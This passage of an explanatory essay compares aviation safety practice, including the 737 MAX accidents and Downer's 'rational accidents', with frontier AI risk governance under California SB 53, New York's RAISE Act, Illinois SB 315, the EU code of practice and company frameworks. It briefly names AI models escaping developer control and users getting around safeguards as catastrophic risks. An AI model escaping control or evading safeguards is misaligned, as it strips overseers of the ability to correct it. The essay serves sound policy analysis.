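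Calculations have a similar weakness, because they depend on assumptions, such as that two channels fail independently. To rely on a result of one in a billion, engineers would need to be almost certain of every assumption behind it. Downer concludes that even the most rigorous assessment can contain an error nobody could have detected, so some accidents will happen even though everyone involved reasoned well. Downer calls these "rational accidents".

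Jetliners seem to achieve the reliability that Downer says nobody can establish in advance. Downer argues that the industry does this without really depending on its reliability assessments. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep most of what already works. Airlines then fly very similar aircraft for decades, investigators study each crash, and engineers remove the errors that the assessments missed. Downer warns that other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, use much the same assessment methods but lack a comparable history of service.

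In an endorsement of the book, reproduced in *HS36 Bookshelf*, the political scientist Scott Sagan also credits the reliability of jets less to "keen engineering design" than to learning from past accidents. The endorsement adds no new evidence.

Safety engineers have reasons to give assessment more credit. In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, Lopes Rose and Leveson (2024) use the MAX accidents to show weaknesses in the industry's standard methods, which implies that better methods could catch more. The evidence from the MAX supports this view, because its flaw was detectable. One test pilot had found the failure catastrophic, and one employee had asked about the single sensor.

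Rushby and colleagues proposed a theory for aircraft software in which a small fleet's safe record justifies flying a larger one. This suggests a compromise, since it gives service experience much of the importance that Downer claims for it. But without a sound initial assessment, airlines would learn from far more crashes.

Fly-by-wire jets were a radical change and now have the lowest accident rate, but that rate could reflect good design, long learning, or both, so it doesn't refute Downer. Downer would expect a new design to be most dangerous in its first few years. The first of these jets entered service in 1988, and the current rate is an average over the last ten years. Even the earliest point on Airbus' chart averages a whole decade, so it doesn't show the first few years separately.

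The MAX also shows that a stable design can mislead, because experience with it applies only to the parts that stay the same and to the conditions in which they have operated. Most of the design had decades of service behind it, but MCAS had none on a commercial jet. Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and more training.

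### The institutions that learn from accidents

Learning from crashes requires organisations with the power to obtain evidence and act on it. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations into the MAX crashes, and the NTSB took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. Flight recorder data showed the investigators what the sensors, software and pilots had each done.

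The NTSB investigates but does not regulate, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own past decisions. Six months after the Ethiopian crash, it sent the FAA seven recommendations without waiting for the final reports. But investigations can be slow. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes IATA's worry that delays in publishing results are holding back safety improvements.

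Aviation also learns from incidents in which nobody dies. Downer, reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, thinks that hospitals and nuclear control rooms could make better use of near misses too. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that somebody would probably have died if the seats beside the panel had been occupied. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day.

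Regulators can order repairs, inspections and new procedures through legally binding airworthiness directives. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued one that told pilots how to recognise and handle the fault but left MCAS unchanged. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. The FAA has a method for estimating the risk from a problem found in service, but the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found gaps in it and recommended more systematic modelling of how such a problem could lead to an accident.

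A regulator's strongest power is to ground an aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, and according to the House committee it was the last civil aviation authority to do so. Other countries could ground the MAX before the FAA did and keep it grounded after the FAA cleared it to fly. *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes how one foreign regulator reached its own conclusions and extended its review from MCAS to the whole flight control system.

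### Which of these does frontier AI have?

Incident reporting is the aviation safety practice with the clearest counterpart in AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and California also has a reporting law. Companies also publish accounts of some near misses, but they generally choose how much detail to give.

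Grounding aircraft has a partial counterpart in AI, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within minutes.

Frontier AI has no permanent equivalent of the NTSB, which can legally obtain records and must publish its findings. Developers do much of the investigating themselves, whereas Boeing did not write the main report on the MAX. AI also lacks an established system of mandatory repairs. Even if a regulator ordered a repair, retraining a model to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere, so the developer would have to test it again.

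Learning from service is even harder when developers replace models quickly. A million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate as many hours in 82 days as jets have flown since 1959, so there would be enough use to learn from, but investigations take time. Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash almost a year after the accident, and in a year an AI developer may have replaced its model more than once.

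The findings would still be useful if the new model had the same flaw, or if the cause was in the company's procedures or the software around the model. They would be much less useful if the fault came from something specific to the old model's training. A developer could preserve more of what it learns by keeping monitoring systems and access controls stable while the models change. It could also release each new model to a limited number of users first. Airlines introduce new aircraft gradually because manufacturers can't build thousands at once.

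An AI developer can correct every copy of a model it hosts almost immediately, whereas the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. This advantage over aviation helps only after somebody has noticed and understood the fault.

Many people also died in the accidents that aviation learned from. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, in which nearly 32,000 people died. After each one, investigators could study what happened and the industry could change. An AI accident that killed everyone would leave no one to do either, so developers would have to learn about that risk from near misses and smaller accidents, and hope that the causes are the same.

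## Has any AI law or company adopted a comparable number?

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by how many people could be hurt or how much property could be lost. The European Union's code of practice has developers estimate how likely harm is, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. The leading developers mostly set capability thresholds instead.

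### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

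- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Both figures measure severity, as "multiple fatalities" does in the aviation guidance, although the aviation class starts at two deaths. The definition's only words on likelihood are "foreseeable and material". If one company put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 10, SB 53 would not by itself stop either from releasing its model.

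The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they define and assess thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Each company chooses its own thresholds. From 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

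New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the act now uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical frameworks. Legislators wrote in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they did not put a number on that principle.

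Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The Illinois General Assembly published a version of the bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that has the same threshold of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely tracking the other two but adding mandatory independent audits. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own framework, but would have no legal limit on probability to compare the framework with.

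### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

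A developer that signs the code has to identify these risks, write scenarios for them, and estimate the probability and severity of each in words or numbers. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", an "unlikely" event with "high" impact, and "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage". The X and Y are placeholders in the original, so the numerical example gives no actual values.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the developer may add risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities or users get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

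This is closer to aviation than the American laws are, because a developer has to estimate a probability and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. But nothing in the code says what probability is too high. A company could put the chance of a major cyberattack at 2% and accept it, provided it justified that decision to the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it beforehand, so they can't loosen it just before a release. (They can revise their frameworks at other times, if they record what changed and why.)

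The code goes further than the 10^-9 target by requiring developers to judge whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. The aviation limit applies to only one failure condition at a time. Nobody has settled how to judge overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave out how to combine risks as different as financial losses from cyberattacks and deaths from a biological weapon. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model.

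### What the companies limit

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. The companies' thresholds tended to be qualitative and often had no explicit link to the likelihood of harm. Several companies described a catastrophic scenario they wanted to avoid, then set a threshold at the model abilities that might lead to it.

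The frameworks differed in detail. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI had "high" and "critical" levels. Amazon, which was not one of the five, had a single threshold for each kind of risk. Meta focused more on outcomes and tied its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Microsoft looked for early signs of dangerous abilities and tested more deeply if it found them.

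It was also unclear whether a given level meant the same amount of risk in different areas. A model that reached level four for weapons might be much more or less dangerous than one that reached level four for automating AI research. In aviation, by contrast, a brake failure and a loss of pitch control have the same probability limit if they are in the same severity class.

Companies often revise their frameworks, so some of these details may have changed since 2025. But in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the usual way developers decided whether a risk was acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also says companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk.

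| Law, code or framework | Limit on probability | Figure for severity | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance | On the order of 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic condition | Two or more deaths | Not applicable |
| EU code of practice | None, but developers estimate the probability | None | Chosen by the developer |
| California SB 53 | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Chosen by the developer |
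| New York RAISE Act | None | Same definition as California | Chosen by the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Chosen by the developer |
| Five company frameworks (2025) | Generally none | Varies | Chosen by the developer |

### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues want companies to combine the two kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model of the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the ability level at which the risk becomes too high. That level would be the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on to make decisions.

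Suppose a company accepts an added risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Its experts think ten groups a year will seriously try. To stay within the limit, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about 1 in 10,000. The company then looks for the test score at which experts would expect an increase of that size. If safeguards kept nine of the ten groups from using the model, the limit for the remaining group would be about 1 in 1,000, so the company could release a more capable model without exceeding the risk it accepts.

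Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship between acceptable risk, capability and safeguards, in which fixing any two determines the third. If a company cannot make its safeguards strong enough, they want it to stop development until it can. But the result depends on the accuracy of the risk model. If the model assumed ten groups would try and 100 did, the same capability threshold would allow ten times the intended risk.

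Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with risk. A capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability, or miss a dangerous one, because ability is only a proxy for harm. Companies could also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend their safety budgets where they would do the most good. And if regulators set a limit on risk without specifying the safeguards, companies have a reason to find cheaper and better ones.

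A risk limit could even justify a looser capability threshold. A threshold based only on what the model can do may be stricter than necessary if few people who want to make a weapon could get access to the model, or if society has strong defences.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Another is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers can't foresee every consequence or be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count. They would start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable.

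Setting a limit also means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. People will disagree about all three, but companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, even if they set no numerical limit.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the model's benefits are large or the risk estimate looks unreliable. This is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it makes the threshold much weaker than aviation's, which a manufacturer cannot set aside on the grounds that its aircraft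 is useful.

### Added risk and total risk

A risk limit can also cover either total risk or only the increase over a baseline, known as marginal risk. OpenAI's framework explicitly concerned marginal risk, and Microsoft's appeared to do much the same. Koessler and colleagues think this usually makes sense where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It makes less sense for a new danger, such as AI that escapes human control, because there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

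They would measure the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Besides their own previous models, companies use baselines such as human performance, an earlier state of the world and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can have a "boiling frog" effect, in which nobody notices the total risk growing. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the previous risk. After 20 models the chance could reach 5%, even though every release met the limit.

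European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to introduce no more risk than the current state of the art. Successive systems that meet this test cannot gradually raise the accepted level of risk, as a series of small permitted increases can.

### Numbers for some risks and scenarios for others

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers, which sort AI systems by the harm they are expected to cause. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusion that companies should use numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where they can model the risk. Where the margin of error is unacceptably large, the paper recommends a set of representative scenarios instead, or capability if scenarios are also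 impossible.

They think cyberattacks are a good candidate for numbers. Security specialists already have a record of attacks to use as a baseline, and reporting systems would pick up many new ones. AI will also probably exploit weak systems before it can break into well-defended ones, so small incidents should give some warning of larger ones.

To illustrate the method, they suggest that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Like aviation's table of severity classes, this pairs a level of harm with a permitted probability. They also want a safety buffer, larger for more severe risks, so that measurement errors do not put a dangerous system in too low a tier.

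Loss of control does not fit this approach well because its possible outcomes vary so much that experts struggle to estimate their severity. It is one of the dangers that lead people to compare AI with aviation, but under the Oxford proposals it would probably get a scenario instead of a numerical limit, at least for now. Cyberattacks resemble familiar accidents more closely and might get a numerical limit much sooner.

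### A 10% limit and a call for calculations

Campos and colleagues give an example of a risk limit that companies might use before they can put numbers on severity. It allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% is only an example, so comparing the limit's form with aviation's 10^-9 target is more useful than comparing the numbers.

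Both limits cap the chance of a described event over a period of time. The aviation limit defines the event more precisely because it applies to a specific failure condition. In the AI limit, "damage critical infrastructure" could mean cutting off power to one street for an hour or to a whole country for a month. The aviation limit also excludes sabotage, whereas the AI limit is mainly about people who deliberately use a model to cause damage.

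It is also unclear whether the 10% applies to each model or to all models combined. If it applied to each of 50 models, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be over 99%. Campos and colleagues want to limit the total risk, so a regulator who adopted their format would need to specify that the 10% covers all models combined.

Eventually they would multiply probability by severity, for example in dollars of damage per year. A 10% chance of losing $10 million would then count the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion, because each has an expected loss of $1 million. Regulators who think society should be especially careful to avoid the larger loss would have to set separate limits.

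Campos and colleagues suggest questioning experts in several rounds to connect a tolerance to a test. The experts might identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Developers could then use those tasks as a benchmark and interpret the scores in terms of risk.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, told the *Guardian* that companies building superintelligence should calculate the probability of losing control of it, though he did not ask for a limit on that probability. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist who set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and put his own estimate above 90%. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would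 find the political will to cooperate on safety.

His proposal would at least make companies disclose their assumptions, but it does not specify what should happen if a company calculates 5%. Another company with a different model of the problem might calculate 0.01%. A regulator would still have to choose a limit and decide which calculation to believe.

### Would companies produce artificially low estimates?

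Supporters of a numerical limit hope it would constrain companies. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that already has a risk estimate has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. If it has to choose the limit first, it can't change the limit afterwards to fit the estimate. A limit also makes it harder for a company to commission an estimate and then ignore it.

They accept that this moves the temptation to the estimate itself, which depends so much on judgement that a company could choose convenient assumptions and get a low number that looks scientific. Ziosi and colleagues add that numbers can create a false sense of precision. A company that reports a 0.03% risk may have no better evidence than one that calls the risk "unlikely".

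One remedy is to use more assessors, including outsiders, and ask each about only part of the problem. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and four others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing or releasing the organism. An assessor who doesn't see the final figure has less reason to aim for a particular result. But if all five were still inclined to please the company and each halved their estimate, the combined probability would be 32 times too low.

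Capability thresholds don't remove the problem, because a company can also test its model half-heartedly and report that it lacks a dangerous ability. But an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test, which is easier than proving that an expert's estimate was dishonest.

SB 53 gives some protection against deliberate understatement by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. When honest experts disagree by a factor of 1,000, a company could defend a very low estimate as reasonable.

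Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to make their own risk estimates. Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public, rather than companies, to decide how much risk society should accept. If companies choose both the limit and the assumptions behind the estimate, a numerical limit will do little to restrain them. The EU's AI Office has no numerical limit to hold developers to, but it is better placed than most regulators to challenge an estimate, because developers that follow the code must send it their risk estimates and their reasons for accepting the risk.
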